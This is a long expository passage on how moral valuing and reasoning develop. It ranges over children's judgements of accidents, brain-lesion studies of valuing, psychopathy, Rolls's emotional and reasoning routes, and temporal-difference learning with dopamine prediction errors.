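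Two results support this order. First, judgements of naughtiness statistically accounted for 98% of the link between age and leniency in punishing accidents, whereas judgements of punishment accounted for only 27% of the link between age and leniency in judging naughtiness. Second, 52% of children wanted to punish the character who had the accident when they were asked about punishment first, but only 30% did when they were asked about naughtiness first. Asking about punishment first made almost no difference to judgements of naughtiness.

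The effect of question order is the better evidence, because the researchers assigned the order at random. The other percentages come from children they saw only once, so they can't show that any child changed her mind about naughtiness before she changed it about punishment.

Adults still judge partly by outcome, punishing a reckless driver who hits a person more than an equally reckless one who hits a tree. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) describes people as relying on states of mind to different degrees when they judge wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character. Experiments that ask only about punishment will therefore find that intention-based judgement appears at a later age than experiments that ask about naughtiness.

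### Does the child lack the value or the grasp of minds?

A child may think that intentions matter and still misjudge an accident because she misreads the intention. Many accidents come from false beliefs, which young children find hard to understand. In the standard test, a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another. When an experimenter asks where the boy will look, most three-year-olds point to where the chocolate is now, while most five-year-olds point to where he left it.

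In *The Accidental Transgressor*, Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) told 162 children, aged about three and a half, five and a half, and seven and a half, a story about a child who is helping to tidy a classroom and throws away a paper bag, not knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. Children who failed the standard false-belief test were more likely to think that the helper meant harm. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed were also more willing to punish the helper. These children seem to object to malice, as adults do, but to mistake an accident for it.

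The Boston results are harder to explain this way. Judgements counted only if the child had correctly said what the character wanted, and some of these children still called the boy naughty for breaking the mirror by accident. Judging naughtiness and judging punishment require the same understanding of his mind, so difficulty understanding minds can't by itself explain why the two judgements grew further apart with age.

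The boy with the ball missed his target, whereas the classroom helper did what she meant to do but acted on a false belief. To excuse her, a child must work out what she hadn't seen, what she believed as a result, and what she therefore intended. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) found that children can in principle take a false belief into account much as they do an intention, but that many tasks require too much inference. Telling children what the person believed makes the task easier. *Five‐year‐old children value reasons in apologies for belief‐based accidents* tested this with apologies such as "I'm sorry, I thought this was my picture".

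The possible explanations predict different effects of changing the story:

| What the child lacks | What should make her excuse an accident |
|---|---|
| The ability to work out intentions or beliefs | Stating them outright |
| The ability to set a vivid outcome aside | Making the outcome less prominent |
| The idea that harm can happen without carelessness | Saying that the person took great care |
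| The view that intentions matter | None of these |

*Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* describes studies in which children aged three to five distinguished intentional from accidental harm when the story made the intention obvious and the outcome less prominent. Children that young must therefore already give intentions some weight.

It is less certain that carelessness explains much. In a 2009 experiment, Gavin Nobes and colleagues found that preschoolers were less likely to condemn a girl for dropping a puppy if she had held it securely and it jumped than if she had held it with one hand. Cushman and colleagues answer that when the puppy jumps, the girl is no longer the cause of the harm, so a child who considered only causes would excuse her too.

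The wording of a question can also hide what children think. In studies from 1996 and 2001, Charles Helwig, Philip Zelazo and colleagues used stories such as one in which a girl wants to stroke an animal but hits it by mistake, then asked whether it was okay for her to hit it. "No" is a sensible answer whatever she intended, and most adults also judged by outcome, which suggests a problem with the question. Nobes and colleagues retold the stories to 138 children and 31 adults. They kept the original question for half of the stories and asked whether the character was "good, bad or just okay" for the rest.

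| Age | Judgements by intention, original question | Judgements by intention, question about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 3.4% | 54.1% |
| 5–6 | 5.5% | 70.8% |
| 7–8 | 4.8% | 84.5% |
| Adults | 1.6% | 87.9% |

With the new wording, children of five and six usually judged by intention, several years before the age Piaget gave. Age still made a difference, since the youngest children were about evenly divided.

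Nobes and colleagues also suspected that some children, when asked about punishment, were predicting what parents do, because parents often see only the damage. When a child judged punishment by outcome, the researchers asked whether the parents should tell the girl off if they found out that she had tried to stroke the animal. Four- and five-year-olds then switched to judging by intention 72% of the time. This probably exaggerates their understanding, because the new question mentions the intention and leaves out the outcome. Still, the same suspicion applies to the punishment question in Boston.

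By five or six, most children have the value but are still learning to apply it. The evidence is less clear at four, because many children that age misunderstand the stories. In the Boston experiment, 28% of four-year-olds' responses were excluded because the children were mistaken about what happened or what the character wanted.

### Harm and rule-breaking at 18 months

Toddlers may react differently to harm and to mere rule-breaking well before they can explain the difference. Kassecker, Verschoor and Schmidt (2023), in *Human infants are aroused and concerned by moral transgressions*, showed 72 babies aged 18 months a film in which an actor tears up a picture with the lower of two tools. The three groups of 24 babies saw the same tearing, but what an instructor had told the actor beforehand differed between groups.

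| What the instructor had said | What the tearing amounted to | Average widening of the pupils | Babies who showed concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't destroy the picture, because that would make me sad | Harm | 0.16 mm | 8 |
| Destroy it with the upper tool | A harmless breach of a rule | 0.04 mm | 0 |
| Destroy it with the lower tool | No breach | 0.07 mm | 1 |

Pupils widen when a person is aroused. The researchers first measured the babies' pupils after the conversation and found no difference between the groups, so the word "sad" had not already widened them. Before the tearing, babies who had heard that the actor should use the upper tool looked towards it more than those who had heard the opposite, which suggests that they had understood the instructions.

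Kassecker and colleagues conclude that the babies inferred harm from the conversation and felt concern for the instructor. If so, this reaction depends on remembering what somebody said and connecting it with a later act, but it can appear before a child can give reasons.

However, the first group heard a complete ban on tearing, while the second heard only which tool to use, so the first group might have reacted to the broken ban and not to the harm. The babies' pupils widened no more for the wrong tool than for the right one, so they may not have cared about the rule about tools. A fourth group, who heard "don't destroy it" with no mention of sadness, would help to separate the effect of the ban from that of the harm. The groups were also small, and two-thirds of the babies in the harm group showed no concern. Kassecker and colleagues call for larger samples and for tests of whether babies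 distinguish deliberate from accidental harm.

Older children show a similar pattern. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* found that three- and four-year-olds and adults showed greater arousal at moral violations than at conventional ones. This makes an early origin more plausible, but it can't show what the 18-month-olds were reacting to.

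### Do explicit norms put older motives into words?

Rochat and Agarwal (2023) argue in *Origins of Human Normativity* that children's explicit norms redescribe motives that have guided them since infancy. They distinguish three levels of normativity, by which they mean judging things against a standard.

*Primary* normativity is present at birth, in built-in attractions and aversions such as a newborn's liking for sweetness. *Secondary* normativity develops over the first six to nine months, as babies learn categories from experience. For example, they begin to sort sounds by the language they hear, and by the end of the first year Japanese babies no longer distinguish "ra" from "la". *Tertiary* normativity comes with language and awareness of how one looks to others. Children show embarrassment and pride from the middle of their second year, and from two or three they protest when someone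 breaks a rule. Rochat and Agarwal call later concepts such as obligation and trust "just veneer extensions or explicit re-descriptions of primordial motives".

"Standard" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. A Japanese baby who no longer hears a difference between two sounds has learned a regularity without disapproving of anything. Rochat and Agarwal acknowledge that bodily regulation, such as thirst, differs fundamentally from norms that people can enforce or protest against, but they don't explain how noticing a departure from a standard turns into objecting to it.

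Their idea works best for harm. According to Dahl and Srinivasan, newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and by their second birthday most children sometimes try to comfort people in distress. A three-year-old who says that hitting is wrong because it hurts could well be putting that concern into words. The idea works less well for excusing accidents, since the broken mirror is just as upsetting whether or not the boy meant to break it. If Cushman and colleagues are right, a child needs a new concept to excuse him.

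### The intuitionist challenge

Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make moral judgements by quick, automatic intuition and find their reasons afterwards. In one of his stories, an adult brother and sister have sex once, secretly and with contraception, and neither is harmed. Most people said this was wrong, and many kept saying so after an interviewer had rebutted every reason they gave. If Haidt is right, Kohlberg measured when people become able to justify their moral judgements, and they could be able to make them much earlier.

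Govrin draws this conclusion and traces moral judgement to the first year of life, when a baby learns from its carer what it is to need help and receive it. He admits there is no direct evidence of how infants learn moral principles. He relies on the early experiments in which babies preferred helpers to hinderers, but the largest replication has since failed to find that preference.

Adults who make moral judgements quickly may still have needed reasoning in childhood, just as fluent readers recognise words automatically only after years of effort. Preschoolers' reasons also seem to influence their judgements, because they treat harm as wrong even when no rule forbids it but don't treat broken conventions the same way. Dahl and Srinivasan observe that researchers who study children give reasoning a central role, while leading researchers on infants and adults treat it as peripheral. This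 disagreement may come partly from their methods, since infants can't answer questions as children can.

### What correlations can show

Much of the evidence that moral judgement depends on understanding minds is correlational, and age alone can produce such correlations. If age correlates at 0.6 with both understanding false beliefs and excusing accidents, the two abilities will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 even if neither affects the other. Researchers can adjust for age, but other shared causes remain. *Priming Children’s Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* points out that false-belief tests also draw on self-control, which a child may need to set aside a bad outcome.

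Ball, Smetana and Sturge-Apple (2016), in *Following My Head and My Heart*, tested 108 preschoolers and found that empathy and false-belief understanding were each related to moral judgements. *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity* reports that, among 130 Chinese preschoolers, empathy statistically accounted for part of the link between understanding minds and moral sensitivity in four-year-olds and all of it in five-year-olds. The researchers tested each child at only one age, so the results would fit equally well if moral sensitivity encouraged empathy.

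Following the same children over time gives better evidence of which ability develops first. In *Theory of Mind and Emotion Understanding Predict Moral Development in Early Childhood*, Lane, Wellman and colleagues (2010) followed 128 children from age three and a half to five and a half and found that their early understanding of minds and emotions predicted their later moral reasoning. But Smetana (2012) tested 70 preschoolers three times in a year and found influences in both directions, since early moral judgements also predicted later understanding of minds.

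Children use moral judgements to decide whether other people acted on purpose. In a 2006 experiment by Alan Leslie, Joshua Knobe and Adam Cohen, a boy brings a frog to a girl without caring how she will feel about it. Preschoolers tended to say that he upset her on purpose if she disliked frogs, but not that he pleased her on purpose if she liked them.

Further evidence comes from people who have difficulty understanding what others think. Cushman and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which autistic people judged accidental harm more harshly than others did, but judged attempted harm no differently. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* found that adolescents raised in institutions also judged accidents more harshly, and that those with a weaker understanding of minds were harsher still. Both results fit the idea that excusing an accident depends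 on understanding what the person thought. But autism and growing up in an institution can both involve many other differences, which may also affect these judgements. Early brain damage is hard to interpret for similar reasons.

Training can isolate a cause better, if the lesson doesn't reveal the expected answer. In the metacognitive training study, children aged five to eight gave intentions more weight after being told not to focus too much on the consequences of accidents. They may have become better at setting the outcome aside, or they may have learned what the experimenter wanted. An experiment could reduce this ambiguity by teaching children about false beliefs using only stories with no moral content, such as the one about the chocolate, and then asking them about the cupcake. If they excused the helper more often than children who had received unrelated lessons, the likely cause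 would be a better understanding of minds.

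## Can valuing and reasoning come apart in the brain?

Brain damage can take away one ability and leave another, so it directly tests the constitutive claim that neither valuing nor reasoning can exist without the other. Certain injuries seem to separate the two. Some animals and children react to good and bad things despite lacking almost all of the brain tissue that reasoning needs, and some adults with brain damage score well on intelligence tests but repeatedly make disastrous choices.

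### Taste reactions without a forebrain

In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren disconnected the forebrains of rats, so that only the brainstem controlled their behaviour. These *decerebrate* rats never looked for food, so the experimenters had to feed them by tube. But when sugar water ran into their mouths they licked and swallowed, and when bitter quinine ran in they gaped and let it out, much as intact rats do. They also swallowed sugar water when they had gone without food but rejected it after a meal.

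Grill and Norgren then gave the rats a taste followed by an injection that made them ill, and repeated this several times. Intact rats quickly learn to reject such a taste, but the decerebrate rats kept swallowing it. They had a reward response but could not acquire this kind of learned value, so an animal can have the first without the second.

It is doubtful that the rats valued the sugar in any richer sense. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls warns that such mouth movements may be brainstem reflexes that reveal little about how rewarding a food is. He counts something as a reward only if an animal will perform an arbitrary action to get it. A rat that can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for food passes this test, because neither movement is a natural response to food. A rat that only swallows what is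 already in its mouth fails, as does a bacterium that can only swim towards sugar.

This is a sensible standard for having a reward as a goal, but it is stricter than a reward response requires. The decerebrate rats' reaction depended on whether they needed food as well as on the taste, so it was more complex than the simplest reflex.

### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing at birth and fluid fills the space, but the brainstem typically survives. Bjorn Merker, who argued in 2007 that consciousness does not require a cortex, spent a week with five such children, aged ten months to five years, and their families on a trip to Disney World. The children smiled, laughed, fussed and cried, and seemed to prefer particular people, tunes and toys. Merker also describes children with the condition who kick hanging trinkets to make a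 noise or press switches to start a favourite toy, and who look excited when it works.

That behaviour closely resembles what babies of two to three months do when they pass the mobile task. If the description is accurate, these children have learned value with hardly any cortex, and pressing a switch is the kind of arbitrary action that Rolls asks for.

However, Merker's observations were informal, with no comparison group like the one in the mobile experiments, and parents want to see pleasure in their child's face. Many children with hydranencephaly also keep some islands of cortex. Merker answers that these remnants don't match the children's abilities, because the children often hear better than they see, even though visual cortex is more likely to survive than auditory cortex. This is a good argument about hearing, but the remnants may still contribute to the children's preferences.

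A simple experiment could help distinguish a habit from an action based on value. Suppose a girl presses a switch to hear a song, and somebody then plays her the song until she no longer smiles at it. If she keeps pressing the switch, the action may be only a habit. If she stops, she was probably pressing it because she valued the song.

Even without that experiment, the rats and the infants born without most of the forebrain make it fairly certain that a reward response doesn't require reasoning. Enactivists can accept this conclusion because they count the regulation of a living body as cognition. This conclusion is a problem only for those who think all valuing depends on reasons.

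### How the orbitofrontal cortex represents reward value

In intact monkeys and humans, the orbitofrontal cortex represents how rewarding a thing is separately from what the thing is. The clearest evidence comes from satiety experiments, which Rolls, Cheng and Feng (2020), in *The orbitofrontal cortex*, review:

1. Experimenters record the activity of single neurons while a hungry macaque tastes or sees a food.
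2. They let the monkey eat that food until it wants no more.
3. They offer the food again and repeat the recording.

After an animal has eaten its fill of a food, neurons in the primary taste cortex and in the visual area that distinguishes objects still respond to that food as before, but neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex stop responding to it. The food tastes and looks the same, but it has lost its value. The loss is mostly specific to that food, and people show the same effect. Someone full of chicken may not want more chicken but still want ice cream.

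The signal can also change very fast. A macaque learns that one picture brings fruit juice and another brings salty water, and then the experimenters swap the outcomes. After one unexpected taste of salty water, the monkey chooses the other picture on the next trial. Orbitofrontal neurons can switch just as quickly. Rolls and colleagues argue that the monkey must be using a rule, since it has had no chance to associate the other picture with juice. So even in a task about juice, the brain uses something like a simple inference to update value.

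Damage to the region changes behaviour. Macaques with lesions in its middle part respond less to food losing its value after they have eaten their fill. In people, activity there rises with how pleasant they say a smell, taste or touch is.

Thoughts can also alter the signal. People found the same cheesy smell more pleasant when it was labeled "Cheddar cheese" than when it was labeled "Body odor", and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changed accordingly. The brain can identify something without valuing it, but language and inference can influence how it values things.

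### Adults who know what to do and don't do it

Damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can leave an adult intelligent but very bad at managing their own life. The region adjoins the orbitofrontal cortex, and injuries often affect both. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, an accountant who had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. His IQ remained well above average, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt after a reckless business venture, and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing their menus, seating and atmosphere.

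In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested what EVR knew about social life. EVR thought of many solutions to social problems, predicted the consequences of each, and reasoned about Kohlberg's dilemmas at a mature level. Damasio later recalled that after one such session EVR added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

The standard laboratory test for such patients is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, and each card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a loss. The losses total $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B, but $250 for every ten from C or D.

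- Ten cards from A or B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
- Ten cards from C or D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy players gradually move to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage keep returning to A and B. Healthy players also begin to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad deck, which experimenters detect by measuring how well the skin conducts electricity. The patients don't sweat in anticipation, although they react normally to a sudden loud noise.

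Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that bodily reactions help people reject bad options. Rolls cites strong evidence against it. People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that severely weakens such reactions, do as well as other people on the gambling task. Tiago Maia and James McClelland also found that healthy players can say which decks are better at least as early as they start choosing well, so they don't need a bodily hunch. The sweating may simply accompany the brain's estimate of a loss.

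Another experiment suggests that the patients' trouble is with revising an estimate. In the usual task, the bad decks pay well at first and the heavy losses come later. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then chose normally. They could evidently learn that a deck was bad if they had not first learned that it was good. This fits what monkeys' orbitofrontal neurons do when rewards change, and means the damage impairs learned value without abolishing it.

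Moral judgement isn't entirely intact in these adults either. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with damage on both sides of the brain. The patients were unusually willing to accept a terrible act that would save more people, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding. Healthy people usually show a skin response before they endorse harm of this kind, but according to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, patients with this damage don't.

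Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* that nine patients with this damage were unusually lenient about failed attempts to do harm, including attempted murder. Most four-year-olds in the Boston experiment already condemned a failed attempt to break a mirror. The adult patients had presumably learned to condemn failed attempts in childhood, so some moral judgements may still need normal valuing long after people acquire the concepts.

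### When the damage comes in infancy

The same damage seems to have much worse effects early in life. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and Damasio, 1999) described two young adults. Patient A, who was 20 when tested, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. Patient B, who was 23, had lost part of his right frontal lobe in an operation for a tumour at three months.

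Patient A seemed to recover within days, but when she was three, her parents noticed that punishment had little effect on her. She later stole, lied constantly and attacked other people, and she neglected her baby's needs. Patient B ran up debts, stole clumsily and threatened people. Neither showed remorse. Both came from stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation.

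The next table gives some of their scores as percentiles. A percentile of 50 is average, and a percentile of 1 means that about 99% of people do better.

| Test | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 37 | 63 |
| Saying what two things have in common | 37 | 25 |
| Arithmetic | 37 | 63 |
| Copying patterns with blocks | 75 | 75 |
| Reading | 86 | 63 |
| Avoiding repeated errors when a sorting rule changes | 1 | 88 |
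| Tower of Hanoi, last of five attempts | 1 | 1 |

Both patients scored in the normal range on the first five tests. Both failed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players must plan several moves ahead as they move discs between pegs. Like adults with ventromedial damage, they preferred the bad decks in the gambling task and showed no skin response before choosing them.

The two differed from those adults in how they reasoned about moral and social problems. EVR had reasoned about Heinz and the stolen drug at a mature level, whereas the two young adults treated such dilemmas mainly as questions of avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They also thought of few solutions to conflicts between people, and rarely mentioned the likely consequences when asked, for example, what someone might do after receiving too much money by mistake.

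Two patients are a very small sample, and their injuries differed. A cyst pressed on both of patient A's frontal lobes, while patient B's damage was on the right and extended well beyond the ventromedial region. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) therefore studied a larger group in *Arrested development*. According to Ulu (2014), in *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, the study included eight people with ventromedial damage that occurred by the age of 16, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, six with ventromedial damage that occurred in adulthood, and 12 healthy people. The data on the last two groups came from the 2007 experiment by Koenigs and colleagues.

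The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports on a test in which participants answered yes or no to 50 questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Some questions set an easy moral rule against self-interest, such as one about harming an annoying boss. People with early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex said yes to these questions more often than any other group. Those injured before the age of five said yes most often, followed by those injured at school age. People injured between 30 and 60 rarely said yes, and were much like healthy people.

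The early group answered normally when asked whether to break a minor rule for someone else's benefit, such as lying to save others from injury. So they did give weight to other people's welfare, at least when their own interests were not at stake. Early damage elsewhere in the brain did not have the same effect, which suggests that the location of the injury matters as well as its timing.

### Does learning moral concepts require early valuing?

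The contrast matters because adults may have used an ability to learn what they know before they lost it, whereas people injured in infancy had no such chance. The argument from the early cases goes like this:

1. Adults with ventromedial damage keep most of their moral knowledge, so people don't need the region to retain it.
2. Children with similar damage fail to acquire that knowledge, despite normal intelligence and ordinary teaching.
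3. So children need the region to learn moral concepts.
4. What the region contributes is the ability to learn how good or bad the consequences of an act will be.
5. So children need that kind of valuing to learn moral concepts.

When a child snatches a toy, the other child may cry and a parent may scold. If neither response makes snatching feel worse next time, the child may never learn what is wrong with it. Anderson and colleagues suggest that damage to the control of reward and punishment could prevent learning in this way.

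But the region may contribute more than valuing. Besides problems with choosing by value, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list impairments after ventromedial damage in imagining the future, thinking about what might have been, recognising emotions and feeling empathy. A child who can't imagine how another child will feel tomorrow might also learn little about right and wrong. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* discusses a different explanation, that distant parts of the brain need signals from this region to develop. An early injury would then disturb a much larger network than the same injury in an adult, and nobody could attribute the result to lost valuing alone.

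Another difficulty is that the questions in the 2014 experiment, such as "Would you harm your boss?", are about what people would do. Someone who knows that it is wrong can still answer yes. The Heinz interview is better evidence about moral concepts because participants have to give reasons. However, only two of the early patients discussed here took it in 1999, and Kohlberg's scoring penalises people who are bad at explaining themselves.

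The early cases therefore make it plausible that children learn ordinary moral concepts partly from good and bad consequences, but they are weak evidence that this is the only way. They are also not evidence against the importance of the simplest reward responses, since both patients still had them. Patient B ate large amounts of sweet and fatty food, and both patients reacted normally to a loud noise.

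### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Psychopaths likewise seem to combine intelligence with indifference, but without any visible brain injury. Railton's shared-learning argument depends partly on what they fail to understand. In 1995 James Blair gave Turiel's test of moral and conventional wrongs to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not tell the two kinds of wrong apart, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

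Oddly, the psychopaths erred by being too strict, tending to say that a breach of convention would be wrong even if no rule forbade it. Blair suggested that they treated everything as seriously as possible to show that they had reformed. They may have been unable to tell which acts deserved the stricter answer, which would be a gap in their understanding, or they may have known the difference and given the stricter answer to be safe.

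In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prisoners. To keep them from doing well by calling every act wrong, they told the prisoners how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even if no rule forbade them. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ.

This much larger test leaves little reason to believe that psychopaths in general can't tell the two kinds of wrong apart. It doesn't prove that they see the difference as other people do, because the instructions mentioned what others think, and a prisoner could succeed by predicting other people's answers. The result is also not a strict replication failure, since the earlier test used different instructions.

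Taber-Thomas and colleagues reanalysed data from psychopathic criminals and found that this group too said yes unusually often to harmful acts that would benefit themselves. The two findings are compatible if psychopaths mostly know which acts are wrong but give that knowledge little weight when deciding what they would do. Psychopaths would then be closer to Dung's amoralists than to Railton's example of a shared failure of learning, although the link with some components of psychopathy still gives Railton a little support.

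### Rolls's emotional and reasoning routes

Rolls explains such separations by proposing that rewards and punishments can lead to action by several routes, which evolution added one after another without removing the old ones. His hierarchy has five levels:

1. Reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem, such as pulling a hand away from a flame.
2. Learned bodily reactions and simple approach, which involve the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex.
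3. Habits in the basal ganglia, which dopamine signals help to train and which can persist after the reward has lost its value.
4. Actions aimed at a valued outcome. The orbitofrontal cortex supplies the value, and the anterior cingulate cortex, further back on the inner surface of the brain, learns which action obtains the outcome.
5. Plans with several "if … then" steps, which use language or a similar way of keeping the steps in order.

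On this account, an animal can have goals, and emotions when it reaches or misses them, without any reasoning of the fifth kind. Reasoning lets people give up a reward now for a better one later. It can also lead them to pursue goals that don't help pass on their genes, as when someone decides not to have children so they can devote their life to music.

Rolls thinks that some of the values used in reasoning come from genes. He proposes that the goals that genes specify feel pleasant or unpleasant within the reasoning system, which keeps its decisions from differing too much from the emotional system's. The list of unlearned rewards in Rolls (2023), *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, includes solving an intellectual problem and helping others as long as they return the help. He thinks the reward from helping may underlie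 part of what people feel to be moral.

If Rolls is right, valuing came before reasoning in evolution and can still work without it, while human reasoning normally depends on older systems for its goals. The satiety and lesion experiments are good evidence that perception, value and habit have separate roles. The claim that planning requires something like grammar is much less certain, and Rolls says it isn't clear how far other primates can plan in this way.

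### Intelligence scores and reasoning about what to do

A defender of the constitutive claim, that rationality includes responding to value, can object that EVR's reasoning was not intact. Intelligence tests supply the question and the goal, and each question has a single correct answer. In everyday life, people must notice which questions matter, decide how much each consideration counts, and stop when further thought isn't worth the effort. EVR could spend an afternoon comparing restaurants without seeing that the choice didn't deserve that much time. If this is a failure of practical reasoning, then his reasoning and valuing were impaired together, as the constitutive claim predicts.

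The early patients' failure on the Tower of Hanoi gives the objection some support, because the puzzle involves no harm to anybody. But their injuries reached beyond the ventromedial region, so they may have lost planning and valuing for separate reasons. The impairments that Schneider and Koenigs list may also be separate, since one region can contribute to several abilities that don't depend on each other.

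The objection works against anyone who treats a high IQ as proof of good practical reasoning. It also narrows the constitutive claim considerably, because anyone who makes it must accept that people can do arithmetic, explain what words have in common and discuss moral dilemmas while choosing very badly. A brain scan can't settle whether EVR's inability to choose was itself a failure of reason, because that question belongs to the old dispute between the followers of Kant and Hume.

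None of these patients had lost all sense of value, either. EVR wanted his business to succeed, and the gamblers wanted to win. One of the closest cases to a total loss is a woman whom Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described in 1983. After a stroke on the inner surface of her frontal lobe, she lay in bed and hardly spoke, although she could follow people with her eyes. When she recovered about a month later, she said she had understood conversations but had had nothing to say, and that nothing had mattered. She may have been unable to reason, or she may have had no motive to. No ordinary test could have distinguished the two, because a patient has to care at least a little about a question to answer it.

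## How does a system trained by reward come to represent value?

Animals and many artificial systems seem to learn value by the same method. They predict how much reward is coming, compare the prediction with what happens next, and adjust the prediction by part of the difference. This takes no reasoning, so even a very simple creature could do it. But a creature can attach different values only to situations it can tell apart, so perception or memory often has to develop before it can learn those values.

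### The value-learning rule

The standard version of the method is *temporal-difference learning*, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. After each step, the learner updates its estimate like this:

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α[*r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

- *s* is the learner's situation, or *state*, and *s′* is the state that follows it.
- V(*s*) is the learner's estimate of how much reward is still to come from *s*.
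- *r* is the reward it receives on the way from *s* to *s′*.
- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate.
- γ, the discount factor, is also between 0 and 1, and makes later rewards count for less.
- The arrow means "becomes".

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. The earlier formula for the puppets' values is the special case in which nothing follows the reward, so V(*s′*) is zero.

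The term γV(*s′*) lets the system learn from a change in expected future reward before any reward arrives. Similarly, someone who hears on the way to the station that the train isn't running is disappointed before reaching the platform.

Suppose a light comes on (the cue), a pause follows (the delay), and an animal then gets juice worth 1. The cue and the delay both start with a value of 0, and we set α = 0.5 and γ = 1. On the first trial, the delay is still worth 0 when the cue leads to it, so the cue's value stays at 0. The juice then produces an error of 1, which raises the delay's value to 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second trial, the cue leads to a delay worth 0.5, so the cue's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0) = 0.25.

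| Trial | Error between cue and delay | Error at the juice | Cue's value afterwards | Delay's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Value spreads backwards from a reward to whatever predicts it. Suppose a light comes on shortly before an animal gets juice, a reward of 1. After many trials, the animal predicts a value close to 1 from the light until the juice, so the juice causes almost no prediction error. The light still causes an error if it comes on without warning, because the animal goes from expecting nothing to expecting juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −1.

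### The error signal in dopamine neurons

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one. These neurons did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share that fire in this pattern at 55% to 80% of the neurons recorded.

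Later recordings showed a more exact match. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that in a task with several steps, monkeys' dopamine neurons reflected the difference between the sum of future rewards and the prediction of that sum. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* suggests that the estimates V(*s*) may come largely from the orbitofrontal cortex, the region whose neurons stop responding to a food once a monkey has had enough of it.

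However, dopamine neurons signal good surprises more strongly than bad ones. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, point out that these neurons fire very slowly at rest, which leaves little room to signal a bad surprise by firing less. This may partly explain why *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* found significant changes in 13 of 44 rat neurons after unexpected rewards but in only 7 after omitted ones.

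Recordings alone can't show that the animal learns from the signal. Better evidence comes from experiments on *blocking*, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a light already predicts an outcome perfectly and the experimenter adds a tone, the rat learns little about the tone. According to the rule, this is because a fully predicted outcome produces no error. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

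Some findings don't fit the simple rule. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a procedure in which an animal first experiences cue A followed by cue B, with no reward. It then gets a reward after B alone, and later experiences A again. Under the rule, A should still have a value of 0, because reward has never followed it, but dopamine neurons respond to it anyway. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that the same neurons in rats respond to both inferred values like this and values learned directly. To infer the value of A, a rat has to remember that B used to follow it.

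Dudhabhate and Costa also cite experiments where dopamine neurons responded when one reward replaced another of similar size, and others where dopamine supported learning without any reward. One explanation is that dopamine signals errors in predictions about the world generally, including predictions of value. Learning what is good and learning what happens next would then share a mechanism, much as Railton supposes moral and general learning do. But a shared mechanism doesn't make one kind of learning depend on the other, and none of these experiments concerned morality.

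### Where the reward comes from

The rule explains how value passes from rewards to the things that predict them, but not where the reward *r* comes from. An engineer supplies *r* for a program. For an animal, evolution supplies at least part of it, through what *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) calls innate incentives, such as food and pain. So this kind of learning can't start without an existing response to reward, such as the response to sugar in the newborns who learned that a stroke on the forehead predicts it.

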